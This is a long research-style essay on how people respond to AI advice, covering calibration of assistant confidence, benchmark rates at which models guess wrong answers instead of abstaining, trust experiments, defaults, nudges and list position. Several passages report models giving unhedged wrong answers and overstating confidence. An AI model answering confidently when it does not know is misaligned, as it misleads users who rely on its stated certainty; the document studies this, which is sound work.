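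Few advisers deserve to be trusted on every question. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whom people trust about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. A person who defers to an expert on only one question can reasonably let the expert decide it without adopting the expert's probabilities. *Local Trust*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes an adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure. Someone who must choose whether to let Alice decide before hearing how sure she is still does at least as well on average by letting her as by deciding themselves, whatever the payoffs.

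In an invented example, an assistant tells a customer that a new plan has a 25%, 75% or 95% chance of suiting her. It gives each figure equally often, and the plans actually suit her 20%, 70% and 100% of the time. Switching is worthwhile for her only if the chance is above 72%. On her own she would never switch, because the average chance is 63%. If she lets the assistant decide, it will switch her whenever it says 75% or 95%. The switches at 75% are slightly bad bets, but together the two kinds of switch suit her 85% of the time, which is above her threshold. If she hears the figure before choosing, she can do better still by reading 75% as 70% and declining.

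### Confidence about someone's taste

When someone gives an expert power of attorney in Dorst and colleagues' sense, the expert supplies only the probabilities, and the payoffs remain those of the person who defers. An assistant that says "definitely A" has in effect supplied both, because ranking the plans requires some view of how much each feature counts.

Suppose plan A costs five euros a month more than plan B, and the assistant says there is a 90% chance that A will give the customer a signal at her parents' house. Plan B certainly won't. If a signal there is worth 12 euros a month to her, the expected benefit is 10.80 euros and she should take A. If it is worth only 4 euros, the expected benefit is 3.60 euros and she should take B. So even if the 90% is perfectly calibrated, "definitely A" is right only in the first case. She has good reason to defer about the signal, which the company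 can measure, but she has the final say on how much it is worth to her.

A buyer has less authority over predictions of what she will enjoy than over how much price should count against picture quality. Other people's opinions can improve her predictions. But if she cares more about price than the assistant expected, she hasn't made an error that better information would correct.

Advice about taste can still be calibrated, but only the person's own later verdict can show whether the adviser was right. If an assistant tells a viewer that she is 80% likely to love each of 100 films, it is well calibrated if she loves about 80 of them. In the phone example, 300 customers accepted plan A with each assistant, but if asked later whether it had suited them, 240 would say yes with the first assistant and 120 with the second. Their answers would not show how many of the 700 who declined would have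 been happy with the plan, because those customers never tried it.

Checking whether an assistant's confidence is well calibrated takes many verdicts. After 25 films, a viewer could tell fairly reliably whether "you'll definitely love this" goes with an 80% or a 40% success rate. Someone who changes phone plans every two years would need 50 years to collect that many verdicts. The company can pool verdicts from different customers, but this shows only how well the confidence is calibrated on average, and it may still be badly calibrated for customers with unusual tastes. The verdicts also have to be independent of the advice. If a viewer rates a film highly because the assistant was sure about it, the assistant's confidence will look better calibrated than it is.

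### What a plain answer from a current model is worth

People treat unhedged answers as confident, so it matters how often models answer without hedging when they do not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 hard factual questions with short, exact answers in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

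The guessing rate, which Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate, covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions left unanswered)

Newer models do not always guess less. In 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in the test, at 39%, but guessed on 81% and 64% of the questions they could not answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured guessing rates of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its GPT-6 Astra. The October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. On this version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and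 GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's rate rose to 59% in November with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

We can use these rates in the same calculation as "definitely". A model has answered every question it got right, and it answers the rest wrongly at its guessing rate. If we ignore partly correct answers, Gemini 4 Argon is therefore 25 times as likely to give a plain answer when it can get the question right as when it can't (1 ÷ 0.04). For GPT-6.2 Astra, the ratio is only 1.7.

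How far a user can trust an answer also depends on how much the model knows. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has the current results, gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated from the published ones.

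| Model | Questions answered correctly | Guessing rate | Share of its answers that are right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 96% | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 93% | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 87% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 79% | 2 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2, so somewhere between 76% and 86% of its answers are right. Fable 5.2 is more likely than Opus 5.5 to guess when it cannot answer a question correctly, but its answers are more reliable because it has more knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has little knowledge but guesses on only 8% of the questions it cannot answer correctly. Guessing can also vary with reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 11% of the time at high effort but only 4% at medium, and a user may never learn which setting a product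 uses.

In everyday use, most questions are easier than these and many products can search the web, so more of the answers will be right. But an assistant that isn't told to stay silent when unsure may guess more. The test also has no questions about what would suit a particular person. A model that rarely guesses about tariffs may still often guess how much a customer cares about roaming, and these rates don't measure how often it does.

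### When acceptance still tracks preference

Accepting confident advice tracks a person's preference when she would still have accepted if she had known exactly how much the adviser's confidence was worth. In terms of the phone example, this requires

odds before the advice × true ratio > odds at which switching becomes worthwhile

The customer started at odds of 2 to 3 and needed better than even odds to accept, so the true ratio had to be above 1.5. She can overestimate the ratio and still be right to accept. If she thinks it is 6 and it is really 2, the chance that the plan suits her is still 57%. If it is really 1.2, the chance is 44%, and her click is evidence that she trusted the assistant, not that she would prefer the plan.

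The ratio has to hold for her own tastes, with each feature weighted as she would weight it. A film service might recommend blockbusters most confidently because most of its members enjoy them. For a member who dislikes blockbusters, the ratio could be below 1, and "you'll definitely love this" would then be a reason to skip the film. If she doesn't know this and watches it, the service will count her as another viewer who likes blockbusters.

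## Do people use accurate confidence cues well?

An assistant's confidence helps a user only if the assistant is more confident when it is right and the user responds to the difference. In experiments, people take an AI's wording more or less at face value, so they judge its answers more accurately when the wording matches the model's chance of being right. They also think less of an adviser who turns out to be confidently wrong, but only when they can see the errors, which they seldom can with everyday advice.

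### What models know and what readers believe

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, and gave GPT-4o mini trivia questions with short answers. For multiple choice, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false. The researchers picked about 350 questions per model across the range of internal confidence, and the models answered 50% to 63% of them correctly.

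In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's usual explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues scored both the people and the models on calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and the share of answers that were right. Discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance.

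| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers, usual explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Readers, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Readers, usual explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Readers, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

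When readers saw the models' usual explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. The calibration gap between readers and models was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. For GPT-4o, the gap was 2 points.

The rows for matched wording come from a second experiment with 179 people. The researchers had each model explain the same answers as if it were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its internal confidence. Readers' estimates rose with each step up in expressed confidence. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, the discrimination gap shrank by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM 2 and half for GPT-4o.

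The researchers chose the cut-offs between the three wordings to get the best scores on the same data, which inflates the result somewhat. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 65% across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 69% for the best.

Readers in this experiment had no chance to learn whether the wording was reliable. They reacted to "I am sure" whether or not it was justified, and the researchers later picked out the cases where it was.

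Longer explanations also made readers more confident in the model's answers. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers' discrimination between right and wrong answers was 54% with the long versions and 57% with the shortest. A company whose assistant starts giving longer explanations may therefore see acceptance rise even though its users are no better at spotting bad suggestions.

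Better judgements did not lead to better decisions either. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording did not help because participants who doubted an answer had no better one to give. Someone who gets doubtful advice about her own taste may be better able to replace it, since she can use what she knows about herself.

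Newer models still give useful but inflated confidence figures when asked. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that higher stated confidence generally went with higher accuracy. But on one hard benchmark, all eight models were overconfident on average, by about 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and up to 60 for the worst model. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate of 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, and five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating suitably low confidence.

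### Do people punish misplaced confidence?

The idea that people presume an adviser is well calibrated until they see otherwise comes from research on witnesses. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments, and Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007) describes them in more detail. In one, 48 students read a version of a court transcript. They believed a witness who was absolutely sure more than one who admitted doubt. But when the witness had been wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief left, they believed the sure witness less than the doubtful one.

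In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both had made a mistake about something else that day, and then they favoured the unsure one. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that adults discredit badly calibrated informants. Children of five and six did not, though they took account of confidence and accuracy separately.

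People do not always impose this penalty. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people to choose between two partners for a task of reading emotions from faces. Some participants read statements in which one partner claimed to have done excellently in a practice round and the other expected to be below average. Others watched videos in which one partner had a confident posture and voice and the other seemed timid. At first, 68% of those who read statements and 69% of those who watched videos chose the confident partner. After learning that both partners had scored below average, only 40% of the statement group chose the confident partner, compared with 67% of the video group.

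A later experiment with 536 people suggests why. Everyone watched the same short videos of a confident man and a hesitant one giving their names and then tapping answers into a tablet. After learning of the poor scores, 47% of participants chose the confident man if they believed the videos showed the men doing the emotion task, compared with 63% if they believed the men had been rating products. Confidence seems to hurt an adviser most when it is tied to a claim that can turn out false. Tenney and colleagues report the same overall pattern across their experiments, including one in which 302 students judged two business advisers.

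A long, fluent explanation from a chat assistant may work like a speaker's posture. It makes readers more confident without stating how sure the assistant is. A customer disappointed by the plan it recommended can hold the word "definitely" against the assistant, but a fluent explanation without such a word gives her no explicit claim of certainty to point to.

### How slowly trust returns

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tracked people's trust in a simulated AI over 60 questions. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned whether the answer was right. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know the answers or look them up. For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide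 to its accuracy throughout. For another group, it was a good guide for the first ten questions, then the AI gave five confidently wrong answers, and its confidence was a good guide again for the last 45 questions.

After the five errors, participants bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the group that had seen none. Their bets did not recover. In a comparison of different numbers of errors, participants who had seen five still bet 5.3 cents over the last 20 questions, compared with 6.8 cents in the error-free group. Yet by then they had relearned how to read the AI's confidence and judged its answers almost as well as the error-free group, getting 90% right against 92%.

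A single confident error had no clear effect, and correct answers given with too little confidence reduced trust less than confident errors did. Distrust also spread between mathematics and trivia, with confident errors in one lowering bets by 0.9 cents on that subject and by 0.5 cents on the other.

The bets are an imperfect measure of acceptance, because a participant could also bet heavily that the AI was wrong. But if acceptance follows the same pattern as the bets, a customer may turn down a good plan because of an earlier disappointment with the assistant, and the company could wrongly conclude that she disliked the plan.

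These participants had ideal feedback. They saw a confidence figure with every answer and learned immediately whether the answer was right, even when they had rejected it. A phone customer may not discover for months that the signal is poor at her parents' house. If her bill is high, she may not know whether the plan was wrong for her or she used more data. She never finds out how the plans she declined would have worked out. An assistant can therefore overclaim for years without customers becoming less likely to accept its advice.

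### Doubt about the whole answer or about each claim

A single confidence figure can hide that one claim in an answer is much less certain than the rest. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail helps. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions using written answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could also open links or search the web. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, one saw a single figure for the whole answer, one saw a figure for each claim in a diagram of the argument, and one saw shading on the words where the model's confidence was lower.

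| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| For the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| For each claim | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| For each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

A useful display would have reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. None of the three displays did, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Shading individual words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%.

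With the claim-by-claim display, people checked outside sources less before answering. They opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. They also became less sure of their own answers. They seem to have examined the display's diagram instead of outside sources, and their accuracy did not improve or clearly decline.

The cues may have been inaccurate. The figures for whole answers and claims came from the model's own reports, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for which the figures were accurate. The displays also differed in both format and detail. So the experiment shows how people use the kind of cues that products can offer now, but not how they would use accurate claim-level figures.

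People may also need to know what to do about a doubtful claim. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, explains why each is doubtful and suggests how to handle it. Their 18 participants checked answers more efficiently with the tool than with plain confidence cues.

### An assistant that sometimes gives no advice

An AI can also express doubt by giving no recommendation. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects acceptance of later advice. Each of 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then switch. For one group, the AI advised every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and twice in the first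 six decisions it displayed "No advice available". The researchers picked those two decisions at random, so the abstentions were unrelated to the AI's confidence.

On the last two decisions both groups got advice on the same terms, always to take one of two good options.

| Share who switched to the recommended option | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skills highly (115 people) | 38% | 53% |
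| Everyone else (340 people) | 73% | 68% |

The two rows show a statistically significant difference in how people responded to silence, but the 5-point drop among everyone else is not significant by itself. The effect varied with how skilled people thought they were, but not with how well they had actually chosen before seeing the advice.

The AI's occasional silence seems to have prevented a decline in switching among the self-rated experts. When their own first answer was poor, they switched about equally often in both groups before the first silence (61% and 57%). Afterwards, they switched 67% of the time with the sometimes silent AI and 41% with the one that always advised. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing up advice repeatedly, and these users reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent. But the researchers estimate that reduced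 effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the 15-point difference remains unexplained.

The self-rated experts did not become more confident in the AI's recommendations, and the advice on the last two decisions was equally good for both groups. If a company introduced such silences and its expert users accepted more suggestions, the acceptance rate alone would not show how much of the increase came from better suggestions and how much from users becoming more receptive. The company could easily conclude that its suggestions now suited these users better. In a real product that might be partly true, because withholding the weakest suggestions raises the average quality of the rest.

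### Comparing how acceptance and success rise with confidence

A company can test whether differences in acceptance between sure and unsure advice carry information. It sorts suggestions by how confident the assistant sounded and compares two quantities:

rise in acceptance = acceptance of sure advice − acceptance of unsure advice

rise in success = share of sure advice that is good − share of unsure advice that is good

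Factual advice is good if it is correct, and advice about taste is good if the person is satisfied later. These invented figures show two phone assistants whose customers respond to the wording the same way.

| Wording | Customers who accept, either assistant | Plans that suit, if wording tracks fit | Plans that suit, if wording is unrelated to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "might suit you" | 35% | 35% | 55% |
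| "should suit you" | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| "will definitely suit you" | 75% | 75% | 55% |

Acceptance rises by 40 points with both assistants, but success rises by the same amount only if the wording tracks fit. In that case, the company can reasonably treat the plans that customers accept most often as the better matches. If the wording is unrelated to fit, success does not rise, and the extra acceptances are evidence only of what the assistant said. With either assistant, a customer who accepts a plan that only "might" suit her gives better evidence that she likes it, because the wording gave her less reason to accept.

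Equal rises are the right standard only if the certainty customers need is spread evenly from low to high. Someone who can cancel at any time might accept at a 20% chance of a good fit, while someone facing a large exit fee might need 90%. If nearly everyone needed just over 50%, acceptance should jump once the chance passed that point, and the steep rise wouldn't show that customers were overreacting. The company can avoid this problem by asking customers how likely they think the plan is to suit them, much as Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely answers were to be correct, and comparing those estimates with the success rate.

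It is easiest to tell whether people use confidence cues well when an assistant's more confident answers are no more likely to be right. The Llama models that Rathi and colleagues tested were about equally accurate however sure they sounded, yet people relied more on strongly worded answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok were less accurate when more confident on the narrow task of judging an author's age from a text, so a user who trusted their surest answers would have done worse than one who ignored their confidence. An overconfident assistant can still give useful confidence cues if its surer advice is right more often than its less sure advice.

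An assistant may be most confident in easy cases, where the customer had already decided on the plan it suggests. Acceptance would then rise with the assistant's confidence even if customers ignored the wording. Steyvers and colleagues isolated the effect of the wording by varying it at random for the same suggestion.

Satisfaction is harder to measure fairly, because the company usually learns only about customers who accepted. Those who take a plan that "might" suit them probably had reasons of their own to like it, so they will be happier with it than the average customer who got the same suggestion. As a result, success appears to rise less with the assistant's stated confidence than it really does, and an accurate assistant could seem to fail the test. The company could offer a free month on the suggested plan to a random sample of customers, including those who had turned it down, to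 see how often it suits people who would not have chosen it.

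## How much acceptance comes from defaults and saved effort?

A company can raise acceptance without changing its advice. If the phone company pre-selects plan A, so that anyone who clicks "continue" gets it, more customers will end up on plan A. In experiments where people make a yes-or-no choice, pre-selecting an option raises the share who take it by about 27 percentage points on average. The effect varies widely, and published estimates may be too high. Acceptance also rises when a suggestion takes more effort to reject, though the increase was smaller in the one large experiment that tested this with AI suggestions.

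### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons why people stay with a default. Switching takes effort, the default can look like a recommendation from whoever set it, and people may treat the default as something they already have, so any change feels partly like a loss.

The harder it is to switch plans, the less a customer's keeping the default plan shows about her preference. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. Under the later rule, a person could remain a donor despite a fairly strong wish not to donate.

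If she keeps plan A because she thinks the company chose it for people like her, she is deferring to the company. Her acceptance is then good evidence of her preference only if the company did choose it for that reason, and not because plan A earns it the most. People seem to consider the motives of whoever set a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them.

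Aversion to loss can keep a customer on whichever of two plans is the default. Suppose plan A costs five euros a month more than plan B and includes extra data worth four euros to her, so plan B is better for her by one euro. Suppose also that losses feel twice as large to her as equal gains. If plan A is the default, switching saves her five euros, but losing the data feels like losing eight. If plan B is the default, switching gets her data worth four euros, but paying five more feels like losing ten. An assistant can produce the same reluctance to switch by telling her what she would be giving up. If she would still miss the data that much after switching, her reluctance is a fair prediction of her satisfaction. If the feeling would fade within a day, her reluctance is only an effect of how the choice was presented.

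### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 data sets, with 73,675 participants, that compared people who had to opt out of an option with people who had to opt in. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 data sets with yes-or-no choices, the average difference was 27 percentage points. The default increased uptake by a statistically significant amount in 46 of the 58 data sets, had no significant effect in ten, and significantly reduced uptake in two. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and tended to be smaller for environmental choices.

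Suppose 60% of customers take plan A when the company has ticked it for them, and 33% take it when they must tick it themselves. With the plan already ticked, the company sees 60 acceptances per 100 customers, but at least 27 of those 60 would not have chosen plan A if they had had to tick it themselves.

To compare the three explanations, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects when the design suggested a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but few studies varied how hard it was to leave the default, so a difference would have been hard to detect. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) covered many interventions besides defaults. Of the six kinds it compared, interventions that changed effort had the largest average effect, at 0.52 standard deviations.

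Researchers dispute the size of all these effects. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change to how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations for all nudges, later corrected to 0.43, and 0.62 for defaults. However, smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data to correct for this. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the group of nudges that includes defaults.

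| Analysis by Maier and colleagues | All nudges | Group that includes defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.66) |
| Corrected | 0.04 | 0.12 (0 to 0.43) |
| Corrected, most precise result from each study | 0.11 | 0.23 (0 to 0.49) |

Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided for the group of nudges that includes defaults. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections for publication bias and found average effects across all nudges between −0.01 and 0.08. They still made an exception for defaults, but they based it on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it adds no independent support. That meta-analysis checked for missing studies and found that, if anything, large effects were under-reported, but such checks are less reliable when results vary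 this much.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes these corrections, noting that 91% of the observed effects were positive. The model used by Maier and colleagues and one of those used by Szaszi and colleagues assume that true effects spread evenly around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. But if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, the published results would look much the same even if few results were unpublished. A method without this assumption gave an average of 0.37 for the positive results alone, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

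The blog Data Colada argues that the averages are meaningless, with or without correction, because they combine studies that have little in common. One cafeteria study in the data has an effect of 3.08 standard deviations. According to Replication Index, the effect is that large because many customers ate everything on their plates, so the amounts eaten hardly varied within each group.

Defaults probably change choices often, but 27 points is a rough guide and may be too high. A company that wants to know how much of its own customers' acceptance comes from pre-ticking a plan would do better to randomly vary which plan is pre-ticked for each customer.

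### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how effort affects the way people review AI suggestions. They recruited 2,784 participants online and showed each of them ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating the kinds of mistakes that language models make.

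Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to find and type the right one. The researchers also randomly varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a £0.75 bonus. They scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to overlook errors to avoid work as weak. Still, people accepted more of the same suggestions without being any better at judging them.

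Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall, though they also rejected fewer correct figures. Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures had a consistent effect.

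Participants may have been trying hard already. They corrected 82% of simple errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The bonus was also small, worth 7.5 pence to the average participant on top of £1.95 for the task, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a larger bonus would have worked.

The phone company could produce a similar rise in acceptance by asking customers who decline plan A to fill in a form about what they want instead. If it compared acceptance on this page with acceptance on an older page where declining took one click, the plan would appear to have become more popular. Asking customers to justify accepting the plan would instead make accepting take more effort.

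### Suggestions that feel like defaults

Writing assistants also save people the effort of thinking of something to say. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. While they wrote, an assistant based on GPT-3, a much weaker model than current ones, offered to continue their text whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side. During the interviews, participants watched a replay of their writing and explained what they had been thinking.

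One participant said that suggestions were "more like a default". They were not strictly defaults, since a suggestion vanished if the writer kept typing, but several participants treated them as text to keep unless something was wrong with it. One accepted sentences because they "didn't contradict" what the participant was going to say. Another found it less work to read a sentence and decide whether to agree than to write one. Two participants at first read each suggestion in full, but later accepted some without reading to the end.

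Refusals did not always mean disagreement either. One participant thought a suggestion was fine but wanted to put the point in their own words. Another, a trained writer, typed quickly to stop suggestions from appearing.

The assistant saved people effort but little time. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar assistant. People who had the assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds, and the researchers estimate that people spent at least 37 of those seconds evaluating them. A company that calculated time saved by dividing accepted words by typing speed would greatly overestimate it.

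In this setting, accepting a sentence shows that a writer did not object to it, not that she preferred it to what she would have written herself, which she often had not yet thought of.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People seem much less willing to say "I don't know" once an AI has offered an answer. For example, a customer who has no idea which plan suits her may not tell the company so if an AI has already suggested one.

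Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them by saying "I don't know". Some could consult an AI, and the researchers had picked questions that it almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

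| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| Recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | | |
| Payment rule stated once | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Payment rule repeated at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with the AI got about 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it. Some people with the AI must therefore have given up correct answers they would have reached by themselves.

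Saved effort can't be the whole explanation, because leaving the box blank was easier than consulting the AI and typing an answer. Participants seem to have believed the AI's answers. In the experiment that measured confidence without money at stake, confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was wrong. But participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. Several stronger models often answered most of these questions correctly, so someone used to such models might reasonably have expected good answers.

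Almost everyone with the AI gave an answer, including many who would have said they had none without it. If a shop's AI assistant has the same effect on customers who don't know what they want, the shop will record preferences that those customers never had.

### Indifference or error?

People may keep a default because the options seem too similar to be worth comparing, which is not a mistake. If so, a default effect of 27 points means only that at least 27% of people did not care much which option they got.

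According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, how easily a nudge moves people depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that weakly held preferences might explain why defaults affect consumer choices more than environmental ones, though the studies they pooled had not measured how strong those preferences were. The participants who checked emissions figures also had little reason to care whether the figures were right.

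In the film experiments, people accepted wrong AI advice even when it cost them money, so indifference is not the only cause of acceptance. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people at each question that money was at stake, they consulted the AI less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. The share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%, so some of the earlier answers probably came from not caring. But people with the AI still answered the other 92% and got only 16% of all the questions right. At 10 cents a question, they lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without the AI.

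Customers who accept plan A because they hardly care which plan they have come to little harm, but their acceptance can still mislead the company. They may leave as soon as a rival offers something similar for a euro less.

To tell indifference from error, the company needs a randomly chosen group of customers who must pick a plan with nothing ticked. Jachimowicz and colleagues recommend such a group for finding out what people would choose without a default. Suppose 40% of this group picks plan A, compared with 67% of customers who see plan A already ticked. The company can then cut the price of plan A by one euro a month for part of the group. If the share picking plan A rises to about 67%, the extra customers the tick brought in may all have been nearly indifferent. If it rises only to 45%, at most 5% of customers preferred the other plan by less than a euro a month, so at least 22 of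 the 27 extra customers per 100 would have given up more than a euro a month by keeping the ticked plan.

This calculation assumes that people choose well when nothing is ticked, which is doubtful if they don't understand the plans. The company can check by asking every customer some months later how well their plan suits them. If the default led people into worse plans, customers who found plan A already ticked should be less satisfied on average than those who had to choose. Similar averages would suggest that the default did customers little harm, or that they were no better at choosing for themselves. The company can also ask customers to choose again a month later. Those who pick the same plan probably had a preference, since indifferent customers should switch more often.

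## How much does the order of options matter?

Suppose the phone company lists plan A first, without pre-selecting any plan or making one harder to refuse. More customers will probably choose plan A. A position effect is a change in how often people choose an option, caused only by the option's place in a list. Position strongly affects which options people look at and click on, but it seems to matter much less once they examine an option closely. In a large experiment with hotel listings, position had no measurable effect on whether customers booked a hotel after clicking on it.

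### Seen less or trusted more

Fewer people see an option near the bottom of a list, and those who do may trust it less than the options above it because they assume the best ones come first.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes as they used Google to answer questions. Students looked at the first two results almost equally often, and at later results much less, but they clicked on the first far more than the second. Before clicking on the first result, they had looked at the second 57% of the time and the fifth only 9% of the time. Students therefore made many of these clicks without comparing results.

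Google usually puts the better result first, so students might have clicked the first result because it looked better. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they secretly swapped the top two results for some students. Judges then ranked the results by how promising their descriptions looked. The table combines pages in Google's order with pages in the swapped order and leaves out ties.

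| More promising result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (64 pages) | 34 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| Second (56 pages) | 15 | 9 | 4 | 28 |

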